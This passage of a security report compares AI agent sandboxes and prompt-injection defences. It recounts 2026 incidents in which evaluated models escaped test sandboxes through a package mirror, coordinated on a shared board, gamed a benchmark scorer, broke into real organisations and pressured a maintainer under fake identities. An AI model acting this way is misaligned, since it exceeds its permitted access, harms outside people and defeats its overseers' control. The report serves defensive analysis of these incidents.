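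*ceLLMate* also refuses vague instructions. It accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon", but gives the agent no access to any site if the instruction is only "purchase a coffee maker". This default is safe, but many people would want the agent to choose the shop.

### One task under each design

To compare the designs' drawbacks, suppose a user wants an agent to find a delivery address in an email and enter it in a shop's order form. The shop's page contains an injected instruction to enter text from other emails too. The outcomes below follow from the published designs, not from tests.

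| Design | The user's task | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | The user has to copy the address by hand | Give a misleading summary |
| Separate browser without cookies | The user has to log in to the email account again | Use any account that the user has logged in to there |
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | The agent cannot contact the shop after reading the email | Misuse the email site, but not send data to the shop |
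| SOPGuard | The agent enters the address after the user approves a warning | Leak text if the user approves or the labels are wrong |
| Chrome's origin sets | The agent can enter the address if Chrome accepts both sites | Copy other emails into the form if the critic misses it |
| *ceLLMate* | The agent can enter the address if the approved policies permit it | Put other text into any form it may submit |

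Chrome's design interferes least with the task, but it relies on a model to decide what passes between the two sites. SOPGuard checks that transfer, but it would show the user the same kind of warning for the address as for a stolen email.

The origin rule prevents the leak to the shop, but the agent could still send a stolen email to an attacker from the user's own account. The same problem arose in Claude Cowork, where the approved address offered more functions than the task required. *ceLLMate* could prevent this by letting the agent read email but not send it. Combined with Chrome's origin sets, such a rule would leave the order form as the main way for data to leak, and a browser could limit its warnings to text that the agent was about to enter there.

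## Test environments in 2026: the package mirror and the connection nobody checked

Most of the leaks described so far began when an outsider planted an instruction for the agent to find. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures that involved no such attacker. During tests of their hacking ability, the companies' own models had reached the internet from machines that were supposed to be cut off from it and had broken into other organisations' systems.

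AI companies run these tests to learn what a model could do for an attacker. The model has to break into a program or a made-up company's network and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the model's full ability, the testers turn off the filters that stop released products from helping with such work, so the sandbox has to protect everyone outside the test.

### How OpenAI's sandboxes got their packages

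OpenAI ran its tests in containers without direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, however, so the containers could connect to Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI hosted on its own network. Such a service, often called a package mirror, typically works like this:

1. A program in the sandbox requests a package from the mirror.
2. If the mirror has a copy, it sends the copy.
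3. If not, the mirror downloads the package from a public registry, keeps a copy for later requests and passes the package on.

This is a common design, and OpenAI chose it to reduce direct contact with outside servers and make installation more reliable. But the mirror could connect to the internet and store data where other sandboxes could find it, which the sandboxes themselves were not supposed to be able to do. Many research workloads also logged in to it with the same credential.

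An agent that could make the mirror fetch any address would effectively have internet access. OpenAI calls this a transitive path, because the sandbox can reach the mirror and the mirror can reach the internet. Microsoft 365 Copilot had leaked data in a similar way, through an approved Teams server that fetched other addresses on request.

### Two months of warnings

The first attempt came on May 8, in a training run unrelated to hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to make the package mirror fetch them and failed. By May 26, other agents had succeeded by using a flaw in Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to later security alerts did not understand its significance.

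In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test exploited another flaw to gain administrator access to the mirror. A monitoring alert led staff to the test on June 27, but those on call advised that it did not have to stop. The agents used the mirror so heavily that it broke down on July 4. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It restarted the tests on July 7.

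These repairs addressed the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but the mirror could still reach the internet. The next day, July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through further flaws in the mirror. The block on direct traffic worked even when the agent controlled the virtual machine, but it could not stop traffic that left through a permitted service.

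### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents found login keys that some Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them along with flaws in the platform's own systems. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other internal systems. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

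Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on July 19, and the company linked that alert to the break-in the next day. By then, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for more than a week.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some of the 198 may have been impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The three researchers came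 from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI.

### Separate agents with a shared message board

OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. On May 12 an agent that needed a protein database file left a note in the mirror, asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents discovered the notes and began to leave their own. The shared credential let them write to the mirror as well as download from it, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

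OpenAI wiped the notes when it rebuilt the mirror in July, without realising how much agents had used them. It had also revoked the agents' credentials, but the new mirror still accepted some changes without a login, and the agents soon had another message board.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this board between July 8 and July 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including the exposed Hugging Face keys, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to try something that might help the others. Wijk and colleagues judged that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results alone.

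A list of permitted addresses specifies where each sandbox can connect, but it does not reveal the risk that two sandboxes with write access to the same service could exchange information through it. The agents needed to download packages, but not to store anything that other agents could read. If OpenAI had made the mirror read-only for them, they could not have left notes this way.

Even a read-only mirror would not fully separate agents. It keeps copies of what they download, so one agent may be able to tell what another has requested. Wijk and colleagues found that agents first noticed each other through such traces. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving each task its own mirror or a fixed set of packages, though either would take more work and storage. Chrome's Connection Allowlists have a related gap because they do not cover messages between pages.

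### Machines that were not offline

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported the results a week later. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of them.

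All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were in fact connected. The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
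- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

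Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the disclosure had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. The fourth incident dated from January, so at least one supposedly offline test had been connected about six months before anyone noticed. The small number of break-ins does not show how often a connection was open, because a model could have had internet access without using it to attack anyone.

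Other companies had hired Irregular too. OpenAI reported that one of its models had also exploited a real website through a misconfigured Irregular environment. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had had a similar incident. Cyber Daily reported that Irregular attributed Meta's case to the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It later decided that this was too generous, because Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish its task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger evidence of a real connection, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.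 The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

This makes the models look worse, but it does not excuse the network settings. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The false statement in the prompt probably also did harm, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

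### Why a connection test would have caught only one problem

Anthropic and Irregular could have found their mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run. That check would not have revealed OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI's sandboxes did block direct connections. To find that problem, someone would have had to trace what each permitted service could reach and ask what would happen if an agent took control of that service.

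In a third case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. On July 28 it discovered that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

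| Tester | Intended network access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Packages through an internal mirror | Agents used flaws in the mirror to reach the internet |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | None | The machines were connected, and nobody had checked |
| AISI | Open internet | Agents used the access to act against real people and organisations |

### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and at first blocked all outbound traffic there. Its longer-term plan has several parts:

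- High-risk workloads and untrusted code from models run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. One layer belongs to the sandbox and the other to the surrounding cluster.
- Technical controls deny high-risk workloads both direct and indirect internet access. For specific needs, they can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting services that these workloads can still reach.
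- Workloads and compromised services cannot change their own network limits.

The two layers protect against a fault in either one. But if both had allowed traffic to the old mirror, and the mirror could still reach the internet, the agents could have got out the same way. Banning indirect access and isolating supporting services address the July failure more directly than adding a second layer does.

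The web service will need the same scrutiny as the mirror. OpenAI already had a web cache before the incident, and some training runs could use it to reach the internet under central controls. In May, agents with this access found exposed Hugging Face keys and used them to create a repository there, even though the service was intended for looking things up. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

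Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In a security effort that began in April, it had already set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

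- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it.
- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before a series of tests, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. This trial has no internet access and ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
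- Prompts give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.
- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model goes beyond its limits.

Checking the network connection would have caught Anthropic's open connection. The supervised escape attempt is more likely than that check to find a flaw in a permitted service, but it can miss one, since OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before the incident. The API, the remaining exception, needs limits on what it can do, because Claude Cowork leaked files through Anthropic's own API.

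Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found that models had made use of various mistakes in sandbox settings. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox, but such mistakes seem common enough to justify regular checks.

AISI also changed its default. It is building more precise network controls for its cybersecurity tests, and internet access must now be "actively justified".

### How far this applies to products

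The incidents are weak evidence of how often a released agent would attack another company. The testers had asked the models to hack something, turned off the usual filters and, at OpenAI, sometimes allowed far more reasoning than its products do. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its released products. Its Auto-review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

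Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two. Both companies tested their safeguards on incidents they already understood, so the safeguards may work less well on new ones than these results suggest.

The network failures are more relevant to products. A company that runs coding agents may well give them a shared package mirror and a shared credential. If the mirror has internet access, every agent has a possible way out, whether it is trying to finish a difficult task or following an attacker's injected instruction. Vendors' preset package lists similarly depend on services that can do more than supply packages. The agents that first tried to get around OpenAI's network limits were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. They were still in training and lacked product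 safeguards, but users of coding agents often run into missing files and blocked downloads too.

The message board also required much less skill than the break-in. Any agents that can write to the same service could exchange data through it, even if they work for different clients. A mirror that is safe for a single agent may therefore be unsafe when many agents share it.

Monitoring is a weaker substitute for these limits. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A closed network connection would have stopped the upload regardless of the model's reasoning.

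### The European Commission's inquiries

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was already in talks with both companies by July 31. Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models have to address large-scale risks, which include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

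Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to developers of advanced models, the office asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not break out of.

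Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents, according to a December 4 Reuters dispatch carried in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

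The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have less power over test sandboxes, where companies run their models with the fewest safeguards, than over the sandboxes in finished products.

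## Default permissions compared across current products

The companies in these incidents had engineers who could rebuild a network in a few days, but most people who use a coding agent keep the vendor's default limits. Those limits vary widely, even between products from one company. Four of the products compared here have not appeared earlier in this report: Claude Code on the web, the code runtime in Anthropic's claude.ai chats, Google's coding agents and the code editor Cursor.

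### Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a new virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, with a copy of the user's repository and common programming tools. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, each environment has one of three network levels:

- **None** blocks ordinary outbound connections, including package downloads.
- **Limited** allows only the domains on a list. New environments start at this level, with a checked box called "Allow package managers" that adds Anthropic's default list.
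- **Full** allows any domain.

The default list has more than 130 entries, and few people would guess from the name of the box that it goes well beyond package managers. It also includes code-hosting sites, monitoring services and the storage services of Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, where any customer can rent space.

Codex's cloud version allows network access during setup, then turns it off. Claude Code on the web applies the user's chosen network access level to the setup script too, so a user who picks None cannot install packages. That may be why Anthropic gives new environments an allowlist by default.

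Traffic to GitHub takes a separate route, whatever the level:

1. The version-control program in the virtual machine sends its request with a limited credential instead of the user's GitHub token.
2. A proxy outside the machine checks the credential and replaces it with the real token.
3. If the request uses GitHub's programming interface, the proxy refuses any repository that the user has not attached to the session.
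4. The proxy also refuses to delete a branch (a separate line of changes) or to upload anything other than a branch.

The third step distinguishes the user's own data store from other people's on the same service, which Claude Cowork's first allowlist could not do.

According to the July version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy let a session upload changes only to its current branch. By November Anthropic had dropped this limit, and it now tells users to protect important branches with GitHub's own rules. Without such rules, a hijacked agent could change a project's main branch.

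Protection of other credentials improved over the same months. In July Anthropic had no safe place for keys and advised users not to add any. Users can now store a key as a "network secret". A proxy adds the key to requests for chosen hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. Storing a secret also opens the network to those hosts, even if the level would otherwise block them. Any command can still read a key saved as an ordinary environment variable.

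Users can also upload a repository from their own computer. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys. It still uploads the committed versions, so a password in the project's history reaches the virtual machine.

### Code execution in claude.ai

In ordinary claude.ai chats, Claude can write and run code to make spreadsheets, slides and charts. The code runs in a temporary container that no other user shares.

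The network default depends on the customer's plan, according to Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude*. The container can reach a list of approved sites on individual plans, but it has no network access on Enterprise plans until an owner allows it. The page lists both defaults for Team plans, so an owner has to check the actual setting.

The approved list has only 16 domains. Most belong to package registries, but it also includes GitHub and `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which Cowork leaked files.

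Claude may have private data in the conversation even if the container holds few files. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction could make Claude read a project or a connected Google account and send the contents out through the container. It advises users to watch for this and stop Claude, which is a lot to expect of someone doing a routine task such as making a spreadsheet. Turning off network access closes this route, although any connected MCP servers can still communicate.

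After Claude uses bank accounts linked through the Personal Finance feature, it may no longer be able to run code in that chat. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, but the effect resembles the origin rule that Trail of Bits proposed for browser agents, because it removes a way to send data out after sensitive data has entered the chat.

### Google's agents

Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, works on a copy of the repository in a new virtual machine for each task. The machine has internet access, and Google advises users to treat it as cautiously as any public or shared computer.

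Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, can run commands on the user's computer. According to Google's documentation, as quoted on the personal blog DeepakNess, the sandbox for these commands was off by default and available only on macOS. Google added that later releases might change this, so the default may be different now. Turning the sandbox on also cuts off the network unless the user allows it in a second setting, according to *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*.

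A user on Google's developer forum reported in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that the sandbox blocked everything in `.gitignore`, a list of files that version control should skip. Developers often put password files on this list, but they also put installed packages there, and the user's Python program would not start without them. The user worked around this by disabling the list between commits, which could also have exposed any password files on it.

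### Cursor

Cursor made a mode called Auto-review its recommended default on May 29, 2026. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the editor handles a shell command in this mode as follows:

1. If the command is on the user's list of approved commands, Cursor runs it immediately.
2. If not, Cursor runs it in a sandbox, provided that it can work within the sandbox's limits.
3. If it needs more access, or fails because of those limits, a classifier decides whether it may run outside the sandbox.
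4. If the classifier refuses, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

Cursor's classifier can read files on the user's computer, for example to check a script before it runs. This gives it more information than Claude Code's classifier, which does not receive tool results, but can also expose it to hostile text in those files.

By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project and temporary folders, and can read files almost anywhere on the computer. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* confirms that they can read the folder for SSH keys. Since October 1, users have been able to limit commands to the project, approved paths and the system files that common tools need.

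The sandbox can connect to a built-in list of about 100 domains, plus any that the user adds. A settings file in the project's folder can also add domains, unless a company's administrator has set the list. The sandbox stops commands from editing that file, but the project's author decides what the file contains when the user first opens the project.

Cursor's cloud agents had a much looser default in April 2026. They ran every command without approval, in isolated virtual machines that could connect to any address. Cursor's *Security & Network* warns that an attacker could use this to trick an agent into uploading code to a malicious site. Users could instead limit connections to an allowlist.

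In a forum thread, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, Cursor staff confirmed a failure in the product's local controls. One mode ignored the user's list of approved commands, so other commands could run in the sandbox without a prompt. Staff called the settings confusing, and Cursor merged that mode into another in May. They also acknowledged concern about the "best-effort" network limits on Windows.

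### The defaults side by side

The table shows what a new user gets before changing any settings. The last column gives the source and, where known, the date of the version consulted. A dash means the source does not specify.

| Product | Sandbox on? | Network | Preset list | Can read | Can write | Credentials | Who can grant exceptions | Enforced by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
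| Codex cloud | Yes | Off while the agent works | 71 domains, optional | Container | Container | Removed before the agent starts | User, per environment | Container and proxy | OpenAI, May 9, 2026 |
| Codex local | Yes | Off | None | Almost the whole computer | Project and temporary folders | On the computer, often readable | User or Auto-review | Operating system | OpenAI, June 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code local | No | No sandbox limit | None | Whatever the user can | Whatever the user can | On the computer, often readable | User or classifier | Permission checks in Claude Code | Anthropic, Oct 21, 2026 |
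| Claude Code on the web | Yes | Allowlist | More than 130 entries | Virtual machine | Virtual machine, and branches on GitHub | GitHub token and network secrets stay outside | User, or owner of a shared environment | Virtual machine and proxies | Anthropic, Nov 22, 2026 |
| claude.ai code execution | Yes | Allowlist; off for Enterprise | 16 domains | Container | Container | — | User or organisation owner | Container and network limits | Anthropic, Nov 23, 2026 |
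| Claude Cowork | Yes | Same setting as claude.ai | Same setting as claude.ai | Sandbox and connected folders | Sandbox and connected folders | Short-lived tokens inside, connector logins outside | User or organisation owner | Sandbox, outside proxy and desktop app | Anthropic, Oct 7, 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Yes | Allowlist | Package sites and related services | Hosted machine | Hosted machine | — | Repository or organisation administrators | Firewall, for shell commands | GitHub, July 2025 |
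| Google Jules | Yes | Open | — | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | — | — | Virtual machine | Google |
| Google Antigravity | No | No sandbox limit | — | — | — | — | User | macOS, if turned on | DeepakNess, quoting Google |
| Cursor local | Yes, for most commands | Allowlist | About 100 domains | Almost the whole computer | Project and temporary folders | On the computer; SSH keys readable | User or classifier | Operating system | Cursor, Nov 24, 2026 |
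| Cursor cloud | Yes | Open | About 100 domains, optional | Virtual machine | Virtual machine | Supplied to the agent; users can hide them from the model | User, unless an Enterprise administrator locks the setting | Virtual machine | Cursor, Apr 30, 2026 |

For most of these products, the network column does not cover every connection. In Cowork, for example, the network setting does not apply to web search, web fetching or MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Claude can also open and change files outside the connected folders if the user lets it control the screen.

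### Broad reads, narrow writes

All the cloud products separate the agent from the user's computer by default. Local products vary more, but those that offer a sandbox usually limit writing much more than reading. Codex and Cursor do this, and so does Claude Code once the user turns its sandbox on. Two smaller products follow the same pattern. Kilo's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox with no limits on reading, and Zed lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer's files.

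There are practical reasons for this. Compilers and test programs need libraries and settings from many parts of the disk, and a sandbox that hides any of these files can stop the work, as the Antigravity user found. An unwanted write can destroy files or weaken the sandbox, while an unwanted read does no harm unless the data can leave the sandbox.

When users complained about Codex's access to their files on Windows, OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon, Gadget Hacks reported. OpenAI suggested the "unelevated" sandbox to anyone who disliked this. Switching is a poor trade because, as Wiesen described it, that version's network block was much weaker.

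Cursor, Claude Code and Codex all offer narrower read access, but none makes it the default. Cursor's new setting separates the files that tools need from the user's documents, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading home folders outside the project. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes custom profiles for Codex that can limit commands to the project and a minimal set of system files.

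In a cloud sandbox, broad read access matters less because the machine usually holds only one project. On a laptop, it can expose tax records, private photos and keys to an employer's servers, so the network limit has to protect all of them. Codex's closed network protects those files much better than Cursor's list of about 100 domains.

### Closed, listed and open networks

Vendors' defaults differ most on network access. OpenAI turns it off by default in both versions of Codex. GitHub, most of Anthropic's cloud products and Cursor's local agent start with an allowlist. Jules and Cursor's cloud agents start with open network access.

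Cursor is therefore stricter on a laptop, where an agent could find years of personal files, than in a virtual machine that holds one project. But the virtual machine also holds the company's private code, which may be the most valuable thing the agent can reach.

The allowlists also differ in what they let through. Cursor tells users of its cloud agents not to allow `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, because that entry would open every storage bucket in one Amazon region and give a hijacked agent a way to send data out. Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web includes the broader `*.amazonaws.com`. Cursor's built-in list is not much better, since it covers all of `googleapis.com` and `cloudflarestorage.com`, which include storage that customers can rent.

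Many developers could manage with far less network access. When Cursor introduced network controls, one user wrote in the *Cursor 2.5* forum thread that most projects needed only the npm package registry and a couple of other addresses. This is one person's experience, but it fits Google's finding that very short lists are safer. The list in claude.ai, with 16 domains, comes closest to being that short.

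When a sandbox cannot start, Kilo blocks the affected tool and shows the reason, while Claude Code by default runs the command without a sandbox.

### Differences that follow from the user

Some of these differences depend on the type of customer. Enterprise customers of claude.ai start with the network off because they have an administrator who can turn it on, while individuals get a working connection, which they might need to make a chart with an unusual software package. Anthropic says it also turns Cowork off at first for organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

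This is convenient, but it gives the looser default to people without a security team. Individuals are also less likely to learn that a stricter setting exists.

Cowork's boundary is always on because it serves office workers rather than developers, but that difference doesn't fully explain why Claude Code's sandbox is optional. Codex and Cursor also serve developers, and both turn a sandbox on by default. Anthropic's choice also reflects its reliance on auto mode.

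A company's control over exceptions to these defaults varies by product. Administrators can require a sandbox in local Claude Code. In Claude Code on the web, they can offer a shared environment with their chosen domain list, but they cannot impose that list on members' personal environments. In Cursor's cloud version, a user's own network setting overrides the team's unless the company has an Enterprise plan and locks the setting.

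### The bug report under each default

In OpenAI's example, a bug report contains a script that sends the latest commit to an outside server. Suppose the agent runs the script and the server is not on any preset list. The outcomes below follow from the documented defaults, not from tests.

Both versions of Codex, Claude Code on the web and GitHub's agent keep the commit in the sandbox, and GitHub's agent also warns reviewers. The approved list in claude.ai and Cowork would also block the script.

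Cursor's local sandbox blocks the first attempt, but the agent can ask to rerun the script without the sandbox, and the classifier decides whether to allow it. Local Codex can ask the user for similar permission. In both products, the commit leaves only if a person or a second model approves the wider access.

Local Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so auto mode's classifier determines whether the script runs. The classifier should block it, but if it misses what the script does, nothing else stops the commit. Antigravity's sandbox would not stop the commit either when it is turned off.

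Jules and Cursor's cloud agents can reach the server directly, so the commit leaves as soon as the script runs. Only the model's refusal or a separate check by the vendor could prevent this.

If the attacker instead collected the data through a storage service on a preset list, Claude Code on the web and local Cursor would permit the connection, because they check the service's name but not who owns the account. Codex would still block it, and so would claude.ai for an Enterprise customer whose administrator had left network access off.

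## Where the browser precedent fits agents and where it fails

Cursor and Anthropic both include rentable cloud storage on lists that many users would assume contain only package sites. Websites made the same kind of mistake years earlier with Content Security Policy (CSP). Trail of Bits takes such parallels furthest. It regards attacks on browser agents as a return of cross-site scripting and request forgery, and would extend the same-origin policy to agents "rather than create new solutions from scratch". Some parts of the comparison support this approach better than others.

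### Broad lists, late repairs and tired users

An allowlist often permits more than was intended, and this lesson applies almost unchanged from websites' scripts to Cowork's file uploads. The mistake happens the same way in both cases, but an attacker gains something different, because websites mostly listed hosts to load scripts from them, while an agent's list limits where data can go. Agent vendors have a better remedy where they can check whose account a request uses, as Anthropic now does in Cowork.

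The browser precedent is a weaker guide to how long repairs take. Browser makers took decades to restrict how pages send data, largely because so many pages relied on sending it freely. Agent vendors can move faster. Salesforce began enforcing a new list six weeks after Noma reported the expired domain, and Anthropic moved most Cowork users to the cloud within nine months of the launch. But fast repairs can be incomplete, as OpenAI's first changes to its package mirror were.

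SQL injection is another precedent. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless site runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many sites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears that generative AI will repeat the pattern.

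People pay less attention to prompts the more often they see them, in browsers and agents alike, but the problem is worse for agents because an unanswered prompt stops the work. The blogger Stanley compared approving every tool call to browsing the web while IT administrators approve things along the way. But people don't ignore every prompt. Claude Code's users were much more critical of plans than of single actions, so the evidence favours fewer prompts rather than none.

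The best-supported parallel is placing the security boundary outside the code it restricts. Chrome moved its checks out of the process that runs a page's code, and an operating-system limit on an agent likewise works regardless of what the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, adds that the model may attack the boundary. Any proxy the model can reach must therefore withstand hostile requests, as an operating system's kernel must withstand hostile programs, and OpenAI's mirror failed to do so.

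Some researchers prefer the operating system as the precedent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's security rules may be natural-language instructions or runtime checks, with no separate, protected program to enforce them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) objects that sandboxing confines the whole agent but adds no protection inside it. Chrome built its own sandbox from operating-system mechanisms, so both precedents support sandboxing the agent. The second objection is about what happens inside the sandbox, where the agent handles private files and text from strangers together.

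### Running the agent's code in a browser

Paul Kinlan, who works with web developers at Google, took the precedent literally. Browsers already run what Kinlan calls "incredibly hostile, untrusted code", so an agent could perhaps use the browser as its sandbox. Willison, in *the browser is the sandbox*, described the proposal in January 2026. It has three layers:

- **Files:** The user picks a folder, and the File System Access API lets the page work with the files in it.
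- **Network:** CSP limits where the page can connect, and sandboxed frames hold untrusted content.
- **Execution:** Programs run as WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code, in Web Workers, which are background threads separate from the page.

Kinlan built a demonstration called Co-do, in which the user chooses a folder and an AI provider, enters an access key and asks for work on the files. Willison found it similar to Claude Cowork, but without a multi-gigabyte local container. In the example Willison showed, Co-do used 26 tools to look for the three most recently edited files, but examined only a sample of the files before it answered. The example shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't test security or harder tasks.

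Kinlan presented Co-do as a test of whether the browser was "good enough". Its interface warns that file contents go to the chosen AI provider. The network layer is also awkward, because Kinlan had to put one frame inside another to apply network rules to the inner one, and Willison complained that browser makers barely document sandboxed frames. As far as Willison knew, only Chrome supported the file layer. Firefox and Safari could let a page read a whole folder but not change it.

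Chrome's newer Connection Allowlists would prevent data from leaving the sandbox better than CSP does, but the provider's address would still have to stay open, as it did in Cowork. The design looks more promising for documents than for programming, because a developer's usual compilers and test tools would need WebAssembly versions.

### Text without an origin

A browser can enforce the same-origin policy because it tracks which site each page and frame came from, whereas a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by keeping user input from being run as a command. David C argues that models have no equivalent separation and calls them "inherently confusable".

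*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why the browser model fails for agents that pick up new instructions as they work, even though browsers also load new code while a page is running. A script usually comes from an explicit address, and the site's owner decided to include it. An agent may find an instruction in a tool's description or an add-on, where its source is hard to establish and no site owner has approved it, yet following it may still be right. Permissions are also easier to set for a phone app, which does a fixed set of tasks, than for an agent whose user can ask for anything.

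This seriously weakens the comparison with the same-origin policy, but it matters much less for the comparison with Chrome's process sandbox, because blocking network access works no matter who wrote the instruction.

### Limits that an agent can probe

People have always searched browsers for security gaps, but an agent can search for gaps in its own restrictions during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI's agents did this when they couldn't reach the files for a spreadsheet.

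Chrome left WebSockets out of its local network prompt for five months, but a website could use that gap only if its developer wrote code to do so. A blocked agent can try another route minutes later, so sandbox vendors have less time to close gaps one by one.

The browser precedent is still useful here because Chromium's developers had already learned to assume that sandboxed code is malicious. The escape through OpenAI's package mirror is evidence against incomplete boundaries, not against boundaries in general.

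### Packages and shared standards

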